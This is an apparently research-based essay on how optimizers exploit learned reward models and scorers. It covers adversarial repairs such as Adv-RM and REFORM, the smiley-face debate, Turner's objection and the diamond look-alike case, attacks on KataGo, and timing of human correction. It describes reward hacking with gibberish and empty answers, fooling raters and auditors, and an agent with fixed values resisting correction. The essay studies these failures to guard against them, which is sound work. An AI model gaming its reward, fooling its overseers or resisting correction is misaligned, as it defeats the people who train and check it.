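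Guarding against every possible reward can make a policy too cautious. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time, acceleration and the distance between cars, with unknown weights. The adversary can then choose only the weights, and the weights it chooses show the designers which features the policy neglects. This version performed best when the listed features were correct, but performed worse when the reward depended on features missing from training.

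### Training a scorer on its own failures

Adversarial training, the main defense for image classifiers, can also repair a reward model. But text has no natural equivalent of a small change in brightness, so developers need another way to find bad text that scores well and to confirm that it is bad.

Bukharin and colleagues use a second reward model for this. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to produce responses y that maximize

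R₁(y) − λ · R₂(y),

where R₁ is the reward model under attack, R₂ is the second one, and λ is about 10. A response earns this reward only if R₁ scores it above the average ordinary response. The attacker therefore learns to write text that R₁ likes and R₂ strongly rejects. Human judges confirmed that between 79% and 100% of the attacks on three leading reward models had worked. One model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another.

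To repair a reward model, the researchers added about 1,000 comparisons in which an ordinary response beats an adversarial one, then retrained the model from scratch. After two rounds of this, their attack no longer succeeded. In the paper's detailed results, policies could then train for two to three times as many steps without reward hacking, though the introduction gives only the figure of three. In the experiments with a gold model, the policies' peak quality improved only slightly. A developer who could stop ordinary training at exactly the right moment would therefore gain little from the repair, whose main benefit is that the timing matters less.

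Adv-RM takes about three times as much compute as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. The method also can't find errors that both reward models share. If R₂ wrongly rejects a good response, R₁ will learn the same error from the new training data.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, avoid the second reward model. Their method, REFORM, uses a language model that already gives good answers to build a response one token at a time. At each step it considers only that model's most likely tokens and mainly favors the one that lowers the reward most. The result should be a good answer with a score that is too low. A language model trained to give bad answers produces the opposite error, a bad answer with a high score. REFORM keeps the responses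 that reverse a ranking and adds them to the training data with the correct ranking.

Pathmanathan and Huang applied their repair method to the 5% of training comparisons they expected to have the most influence. The repaired reward models held up better on average when answers became wordier or when harmful words were repeated or misspelled, but slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals. On 512 ordinary comparisons from each of two datasets, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% (three fewer correct) and from 68.8% to 67.0% (nine fewer). They don't claim general robustness, because their search can't produce every possible failure.

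In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) attack the reward model throughout its training. A generator rewrites a correct step in a mathematical solution, and the process reward model classifies the new step as correct or incorrect. Fixed rules determine whether the step is actually correct by comparing it with a reference solution. The generator receives a reward of 1 for an incorrect step that the reward model accepts, 0 for an incorrect step that it rejects, and −1 for a step that is still correct. Half of the reward model's examples are correct steps, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the model continues to detect errors from earlier in training.

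Juneja and colleagues report that problem-solving models guided by this scorer were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average than with the strongest earlier one, and 5.3 points more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of problem. The first figure may be too high, since an unweighted average of the paper's results for four solvers and five mathematics benchmarks gives a lead of about 2.3 points over ReST-MCTS, the best earlier scorer. The gain is useful, but the solvers drew at most five candidates per step and didn't learn from the score, so it doesn't show whether the scorer would stay reliable as the reward in reinforcement learning.

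Another fix changes the training rule instead of the examples. The usual rule constrains only the differences between scores, so the scores themselves can become extreme and dominate reinforcement learning. In 2025, Jiwoo Hong and colleagues proposed sum-to-zero regularization, which discourages extreme scores by adding a penalty when the scores in a training batch don't add up to zero. It can't correct a wrong ranking, so best-of-n sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores, will still return a bad response if it ranks first.

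### Who has tested the repairs

Many defenses of image classifiers looked strong until someone other than their inventors attacked them. The papers on Adv-RM, REFORM and the adversarial process method report only attacks on the repaired reward models by the people who built the defenses. Adv-RM's repaired model resisted the same kind of attack that had supplied its training examples.

Tamber and colleagues point out that Bukharin and colleagues never tried standard attacks on their repaired models. Tamber and colleagues' results suggest this matters. Training a reward model on simple edits such as typos cut the success rate of those edits from 93% to 67%, but the rate for replacement words that fit the context fell only from 99% to 96%. Combining four kinds of adversarial training lowered the rate for simple edits to 63%. Contextual replacements still worked 97% of the time, although they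 needed 83 steps on average instead of 49.

These figures come from attacks with a large budget. At the stronger KL penalty, policies trained on the hardened reward models won 46% of direct comparisons with policies trained on the ordinary one and lost 39% to 40%.

Outside groups have tested some of these remedies, with mixed results. Bukharin and colleagues trained policies on RRM, another group's method, which teaches a reward model to reject good responses to the wrong prompt. They found it effective but much less stable than Adv-RM. Liu and colleagues found that the discriminator in Laidlaw and colleagues' method was weak, and that an ensemble improved the true reward only slightly in their language model test. Both groups were comparing these remedies with their own methods, so they had an interest in finding faults.

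### Fresh labels on the optimizer's outputs

The most direct repair is to measure the true objective on what the optimizer finds and retrain the scorer on the results. In the earlier example, the scorer overrates ten worthless plans in a million. Random checks would almost never find them, but the optimizer picks one every round until all ten are corrected. Checking its choice and correcting the score each time therefore fixes all ten errors in ten rounds, and in the eleventh the optimizer picks the best plan.

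Kim and colleagues describe this approach as online optimization or active learning. It usually selects designs with both a high predicted score and high uncertainty, because measuring these improves the scorer most. Pessimistic methods avoid the same designs because they can't take new measurements. A laboratory can use both approaches in sequence, first using its budget to measure the most informative designs, then making the final choice with a cautious search.

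Real scorers may have far more than ten errors. A reward model that overrates one string of gibberish probably overrates an enormous number of others, too many to correct one at a time. Relabeling helps only if the scorer generalizes from each correction to similar errors. Zhao and colleagues' retrained judges generalized this way for short empty phrases, but policies in Lyu and colleagues' experiments switched to a new kind of empty answer each time a fixed rule blocked the old one. Labeling also has to continue throughout training, because each round can lead the policy to outputs that no one has checked.

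The other limit is cost, since a single measurement in drug discovery can require a clinical trial. Human ratings of text are cheaper, but Bukharin and colleagues note that they are still expensive and that raters can easily miss small faults. If raters can't see that an answer is wrong, they will repeat the error when they label it again.

| Remedy | Main assumption | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
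| KL penalty | The scorer is accurate near the original model's outputs | Rare, enormous errors cost almost no divergence |
| Early stopping | Someone can tell when quality peaks | The peak comes at different times in different setups |
| Quantilizer | The base distribution rarely does harm | The bound multiplies over successive decisions |
| Ensemble or uncertainty discount | Models disagree where they are wrong | Errors that all the models share |
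| Conservative model | The final search goes no further than the one in training | Longer searches, and lower scores for good new designs |
| Max-min training | The correlation is known and the reference policy covers every situation | No guarantee in situations the reference policy never reaches |
| Adversarial training | Later errors resemble those that the attack found | Other kinds of attack still succeed |
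| Fresh labels | Labelers recognize bad outputs and keep up with the policy | High cost, and outputs that fool the labelers |

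## Whether a safe AI needs a robust learned objective

None of these remedies removes every error from a learned score. Researchers disagree about whether the remaining errors would make a highly capable AI dangerous. The dispute began in 2001 with a proposal to make machines value human happiness.

### Happy people and tiny smiley faces

The proposal came from Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) argued against governing machines by fixed rules, because a superintelligent machine could look for loopholes. Instead, simple machines would learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned recognition into far more capable machines as a permanent source of reward. In modern terms, this is a reward model that stays fixed while a much stronger system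 optimizes its score. Hibbard saw that the choice of score mattered, since a machine that maximized average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), thought the proposal would be fatal. In a 2003 mailing-list exchange, he objected that enormous numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a recognizer. A 2006 draft book chapter contains the better-known version, in which the machine fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The machine would seem to work well at first, because a weak machine can produce smiles only by pleasing people.

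Hibbard replied in 2003 that intelligence depends on a model of the world, and that a good model connects happiness with family, food, freedom and friends. A baby starts out valuing warmth and milk and ends up valuing its mother. Hibbard added in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that the smiley-face story contradicts itself, because its machine is clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

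Yudkowsky answered by email in June 2006, and again in the essay *Magical Categories* (2008), that telling two images apart is different from classifying them as people would. A superintelligent machine could tell a smiley face from a human face. But if its training examples were some smiles labeled positive and some frowns, cats and boats labeled negative, those labels would not determine whether a microscopic smiley face is positive or negative. There are N = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and so 2ᴺ ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. By themselves, a million labeled images determine the classification of only those million.

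The learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others, decides the rest. The counting argument doesn't show that this bias will be bad. The same count applies to modern classifiers, yet they get most unfamiliar photographs right. But the argument does rebut the charge of contradiction. A machine could know that smiley faces aren't happy people and still make smiley faces, because its reward comes from the recognizer and not from its general knowledge.

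Hibbard pointed out in an email of 5 June 2006 that he had already changed the design. Since 2004 he had favored a recognizer that keeps learning from whether people agree with its judgments. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that the machine could then mass-produce things that resemble people saying yes.

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) considered the smiley-face argument moot but conceded that he had made a different mistake, because the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. People altered to be content with anything might really be content, so even a perfect measure of contentment would reward altering them. Yudkowsky made a similar point about a perfect smile detector, which would reward a machine for wiring people's faces into permanent smiles. Robustness is therefore not enough for safety, but these examples don't settle whether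 safety requires it.

### Pointing an AI at a concept it already has

Hibbard's remark about world models resembles a more recent proposal. If a capable AI already has a rich concept of happiness, developers could try to make that concept its goal, without training a separate recognizer.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, explains in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) why this is hard. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks which is better. In one, a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks the two worlds about equally. The person cares about a latent variable, which people infer with their model of the world and don't observe directly. To aim an AI at such a variable, developers have to find its counterpart in the AI's model, if there is one. Wentworth considers this "pointers" part conceptually harder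 than the "values" part.

A capable AI will understand a concept described in English, but developers would still have to make the AI pursue what it understands. The AI's concept might also leave something out. For example, its concept of a fusion power plant might include everything needed for efficient fusion but none of the safety measures that a person takes for granted.

Thane Ruthenis hopes to find the right concepts by reading the AI's world model directly. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners arrive at much the same concepts because of how the world is structured. Ruthenis also expects a world model to store its concepts in a consistent format, because the rest of the AI has to use them. Decoding that format might therefore reveal all the concepts at once. Developers could then retrain the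 AI to pursue a chosen concept, or keep only the world model and build a new planner on top of it.

Ruthenis acknowledges that the evidence on that format is mixed. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its answers about the tower reflected the change, but its answers about Rome didn't mention the tower. Ruthenis suspects that the language models of the time were too weak to need a unified world model.

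A concept found this way is still a learned representation. If a planner looks for the plan whose predicted outcome most strongly activates "diamond", an error in the concept matters just as an error in a reward model does. The AI learned the concept to predict ordinary events, not to judge plans selected for activating it. The proposal may reduce the number of labels developers need, as the experiments with probes suggest, but it doesn't remove the effect of selection.

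### The argument in five premises

The case that safety requires a robust learned objective can be written as follows.

1. The AI's goal is a learned score.
2. The AI searches widely for whatever scores highest.
3. Some false instances outscore all the true ones, and the search can reach them.
4. Those outcomes are bad.
5. Nobody corrects the error in time.

The argument needs all five premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, should give the conclusion only a 33% chance. A design that makes any one premise false would be safe from this particular failure without a robust objective.

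### Valuing diamonds or valuing a high rating

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objects that a capable agent doesn't have to aim at high evaluations. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the boy cares only about choosing plans that she would rate highly. As he gets smarter, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans involving the teacher slightly higher. Eventually he finds plans that involve no work but would earn an enormous rating. In the other version, the boy values hard work itself. He still compares a few plans and picks the one that seems best, but he isn't looking for a plan that would make anyone's judgment fail.

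Turner concludes that designers should give up on agents that aim for a high rating, however good the rater. He points out that the problem looks just as severe for planting flowers or playing tic-tac-toe as for serving human values. To him, this suggests that the design is at fault rather than the complexity of the goal.

The CoinRun agent, which learned to go right instead of seeking coins, supports part of Turner's view, because the reward shaped its behavior without becoming its goal. But it also shows a problem with the example of the boy who values hard work, since nobody knows how to ensure that training instills the intended value instead of something that accompanied it. Turner replies that a small difference in values is much less dangerous than an agent that searches for a rater's mistakes. For example, a fanatic who loves pink diamonds and one who loves white diamonds will both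 make diamonds.

Turner's objection is about what a trained agent pursues, and he explicitly sets aside the scores used to train it. But training is itself a search for high scores, and it produced high-scoring gibberish and empty answers, whatever the resulting models were pursuing. Robot planners also search directly for plans with a high learned score. His objection is most relevant to future agents that form their own goals, and for those agents it depends on a detailed but speculative account of how such goals might develop.

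### Would a diamond maker make look-alikes?

To make the disagreement more concrete, suppose an agent has learned to value diamonds, but its concept of a diamond also covers a look-alike that is much easier to produce. The agent could score far higher by making look-alikes, but would it choose to do so?

Those who side with Turner say the agent probably wouldn't make look-alike diamonds. Training rewarded it for thoughts that led to real diamonds, such as studying geology or asking a jeweler. These habits still lead to real diamonds after training, and each success strengthens them. Making look-alikes requires a different process, which the agent has no particular reason to investigate, because it has never seen a look-alike and thinking about how to find objects that score too high on its diamond concept never helped it get diamonds.

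The other side replies that a capable planner will look for the way to get the most diamonds for the least effort, and that the look-alike is a good answer by the planner's own standards. The agent doesn't have to examine its own code or try to deceive itself. An agent that values having a million dollars wouldn't plan to implant a false memory of being rich, because it can already see that the plan produces no money. But if its concept of money includes counterfeit notes, it would consider printing them an excellent plan. People extend their values in similar ways. Someone who cares about saving lives might come to favor copying minds into computers, although nothing like that was part of human evolution.

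Whether an agent encounters the look-alike depends largely on how close the look-alike is to the ordinary ways of getting a diamond. An agent that buys diamonds from jewelers may never come across it. One that tests thousands of cheaper materials in a laboratory probably will, and it will count the discovery as a success. The more original the work developers expect from an agent, the less they can rely on its usual methods to keep it away from such discoveries.

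An agent that knew its evaluations were fallible might protect itself by not searching for the plan it rates highest, just as people who know they are easily persuaded don't hire someone to write the most persuasive proposal possible. It would also save computing time, since no agent can examine every plan. Limiting the search this way would help with errors that the agent can recognize as errors, but in the diamond example the agent sees nothing wrong with the look-alike. There is also no reason to expect shortcuts that save computing time to exclude the plans that people would reject.

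A more practical way to limit the search is to choose only among typical candidates. Suppose someone draws 10,000 portraits from an image generator and keeps the five that a face classifier rates highest. Some patterns of noise would score higher, but the generator almost never produces noise, so all five would very probably be faces. If one output in a billion were a high-scoring non-face, the chance of finding one among the five would be at most 1 in 100,000. Protein designers benefited from the same effect when they sampled sequences from ProteinMPNN.

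The protection weakens as the search grows. With a trillion portraits, the generator would produce about 1,000 of those non-faces on average, and they could fill all five places. Searching the generator's inputs directly, as Reznik and colleagues did, can find errors even more efficiently. Considering only two or three plans isn't necessarily safe either, because if the generator was trained to propose high-scoring plans, much of the search already happened during training.

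### Whether better models have better concepts

The premise that false instances exist and score highest seems to have weakened as models have improved. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Zack M. Davis describes an older worry that programmers would forget to specify some essential part of human values. Image generators draw faces with nostrils, although no one lists the parts of a face for them. But Davis points out that a function that is right about nearly all natural inputs may still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search.

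One of his examples, from Gilmer and colleagues, shows how large the hidden errors can be. They trained a network to tell whether a point in a high-dimensional space lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. After a million training examples, it made no errors on 10 million test points, but most of the axes of its ellipsoidal decision boundary were wrong.

A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier computes

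s(x) = Σ aᵢxᵢ²

and answers "inner sphere" whenever s is below 1. It is right about every point only if each aᵢ is between 0.59 and 1. Now let there be 500 dimensions, with half of the coefficients at 0.4 and half at 1.2, so that all 500 are wrong. For random points, the errors average out. The value of s is about 0.80 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, with standard deviations of only about 0.03 and 0.04, so a random test would practically never find a mistake. But a point on the outer sphere that lies along an axis with a coefficient of 0.4 has an s of 1.69 × 0.4, or 0.68, and the classifier puts it on the wrong sphere. An optimizer could find that point easily.

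A person would soon notice that every point is at a distance of either 1 or 1.3 from the center, and would then make no errors. Optimists hope that more capable models will find the simple, correct rule in the same way.

Davis calls the robustness of machine learning a potential crux for predictions about advanced AI, and quotes a 2018 disagreement about it. Yudkowsky expected that training by gradient descent would leave "weird squiggles" in what a network learns, and that no practical amount of computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, guessed that adversarial training would probably work against small perturbations if the network and its dataset were large enough. Davis leaned toward Christiano's view, mainly because of the images Gaziv and colleagues made, which changed both a robust network's answers and people's.

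Later results on small images give each of them some support. Robust accuracy has kept rising with larger networks and more data, as Christiano expected. But Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that current methods would need an impractical amount of computing power to reach their limit. Salvatore and colleagues also still found images that looked like noise but got high scores from robust networks.

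A comment on Davis's essay raises a further difficulty with adversarial training, which needs a limit on what the attacker may do and a correct label for each attacked input. Developers can assume that small changes to a photograph don't change its label. But there is no such limit for an AI that can change the world in any way, and people may not know how to label the results.

Greater skill doesn't guarantee robustness either. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person, combines a learned evaluation of positions with a search through possible moves. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that FAR.AI's researchers and their colleagues used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo to train an opponent that won 97% of games against a superhuman version of it. Giving KataGo more time to search made it harder to beat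 but didn't remove the weakness. However, these games don't show that KataGo's own search would have led it into the errors, because an outside opponent was looking for them.

### When a mistaken concept does harm

People's concepts aren't perfectly robust either, and most people still manage to get what they want. Someone who buys a fake diamond loses some money but can still tell diamonds from ordinary stones. FAR.AI similarly would count robustness as solved even if attackers could permanently trick an AI into giving them 10% more in a trade, or could temporarily divert most of its resources, as long as they couldn't cause a catastrophe.

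The comparison with people is less reassuring for an AI with far more power than anyone around it. A person with a strange idea of the good life is usually kept in check by others who disagree and have similar abilities. When those checks fail, the results can be severe, as when cult members give up their possessions or even their lives. An AI that reorganizes an economy could do far more harm than one that misjudges a purchase, even if both have the same flaw in their concepts.

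Designers can also make false instances less attractive, for example by capping the score. If a good plan reaches the cap, the AI has no reason to prefer a bizarre one. But bad plans may reach it too, and then the outcome depends on how the AI chooses among all the plans with the maximum score. Quantilizers are one attempt to make that choice safer.

### Correcting the goal in time

Hibbard's revised design relied on continual correction, and many developers would rely on it today. Yudkowsky objected in his first email reply to Hibbard that a young AI can't build molecular smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to label them as mistakes. By the time it can build them, he argued, it is too powerful for anyone's disapproval to matter.

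This assumes that the AI goes from harmless to unstoppable with no stage in between when people can see its mistakes and still fix them. If its abilities grow gradually, the first look-alike diamonds should appear while developers can still reject them. Some mistakes are easy to see, such as the empty answers that fooled language-model judges.

Correction only works if people review the outputs soon enough, though. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that a policy can start exploiting a judge within about 100 training steps. Hourly reviews might catch this in time, depending on the speed of training, but a review at the end would not. According to FAR.AI's essay, timing also matters when developers update the reward model during training, because the policy may find new errors faster than people can correct the old ones. Correction also fails if the mistake fools the people making the corrections,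 and rewarding a policy for convincing them pushes it to find such mistakes.

How an AI learns after release also matters. If its policy keeps changing while the scorer stays fixed, the AI can keep finding errors in the scorer that no one will correct. One precaution is to stop updating any part of the AI on tasks whose results people can't judge.

An agent with stable values of its own would create a different problem. Turner expects the boy who values hard work to notice that his values might drift and to prevent it. This is good if his values are right, but if training gave him slightly wrong ones, the same tendency could lead him to resist correction.

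### Which training methods invite exploitation

FAR.AI's 2023 essay ranks several ways of training a safe AI by how likely the main AI is to exploit the helper models that train or check it. The ratings are FAR.AI's subjective judgments.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
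| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge AI | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeated imitation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The first two methods rank as risky because the helper's score is what training increases. Imitation has no such score to inflate, but it reaches only about human performance. Amplification tries to go further by letting an imitating model ask copies of itself questions, then training a new model on the combined answers. The model has an incentive to avoid questions that would confuse its copies, but one corrupted answer could corrupt every answer that depends on it. An auditing tool only inspects the finished AI, so training doesn't directly reward the AI for fooling the tool.

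Turner's argument raises a question about the table's "incentive" column, which doesn't separate the risk that training will find a reward model's errors from the risk that the trained AI will look for them afterward. The first risk doesn't imply the second. The table also doesn't show how much harm an exploited helper would do. Reinforcement learning on a reward model has the highest rating, but Tamber and colleagues improved a language model this way with a reward model that was easy to fool.

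In the same essay, FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution), a 45% chance that they would solve it afterward, and 35% that they never would. It therefore favors "fault-tolerant alignment", methods that still work when some of the models are exploitable. Carlini similarly advises avoiding problems that depend on solving adversarial examples.

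One such method is to keep some checks out of training, which requires discipline from the developers as well as a good tool. Suppose a flawed AI has a 10% chance of passing an audit, and the developers respond to each failure by changing a few settings and training again. If the flaw remains and each attempt is independent, there is a 65% chance that a flawed AI will pass within ten attempts. The developers would then have optimized against the audit themselves, even though no training run used its result as a reward.
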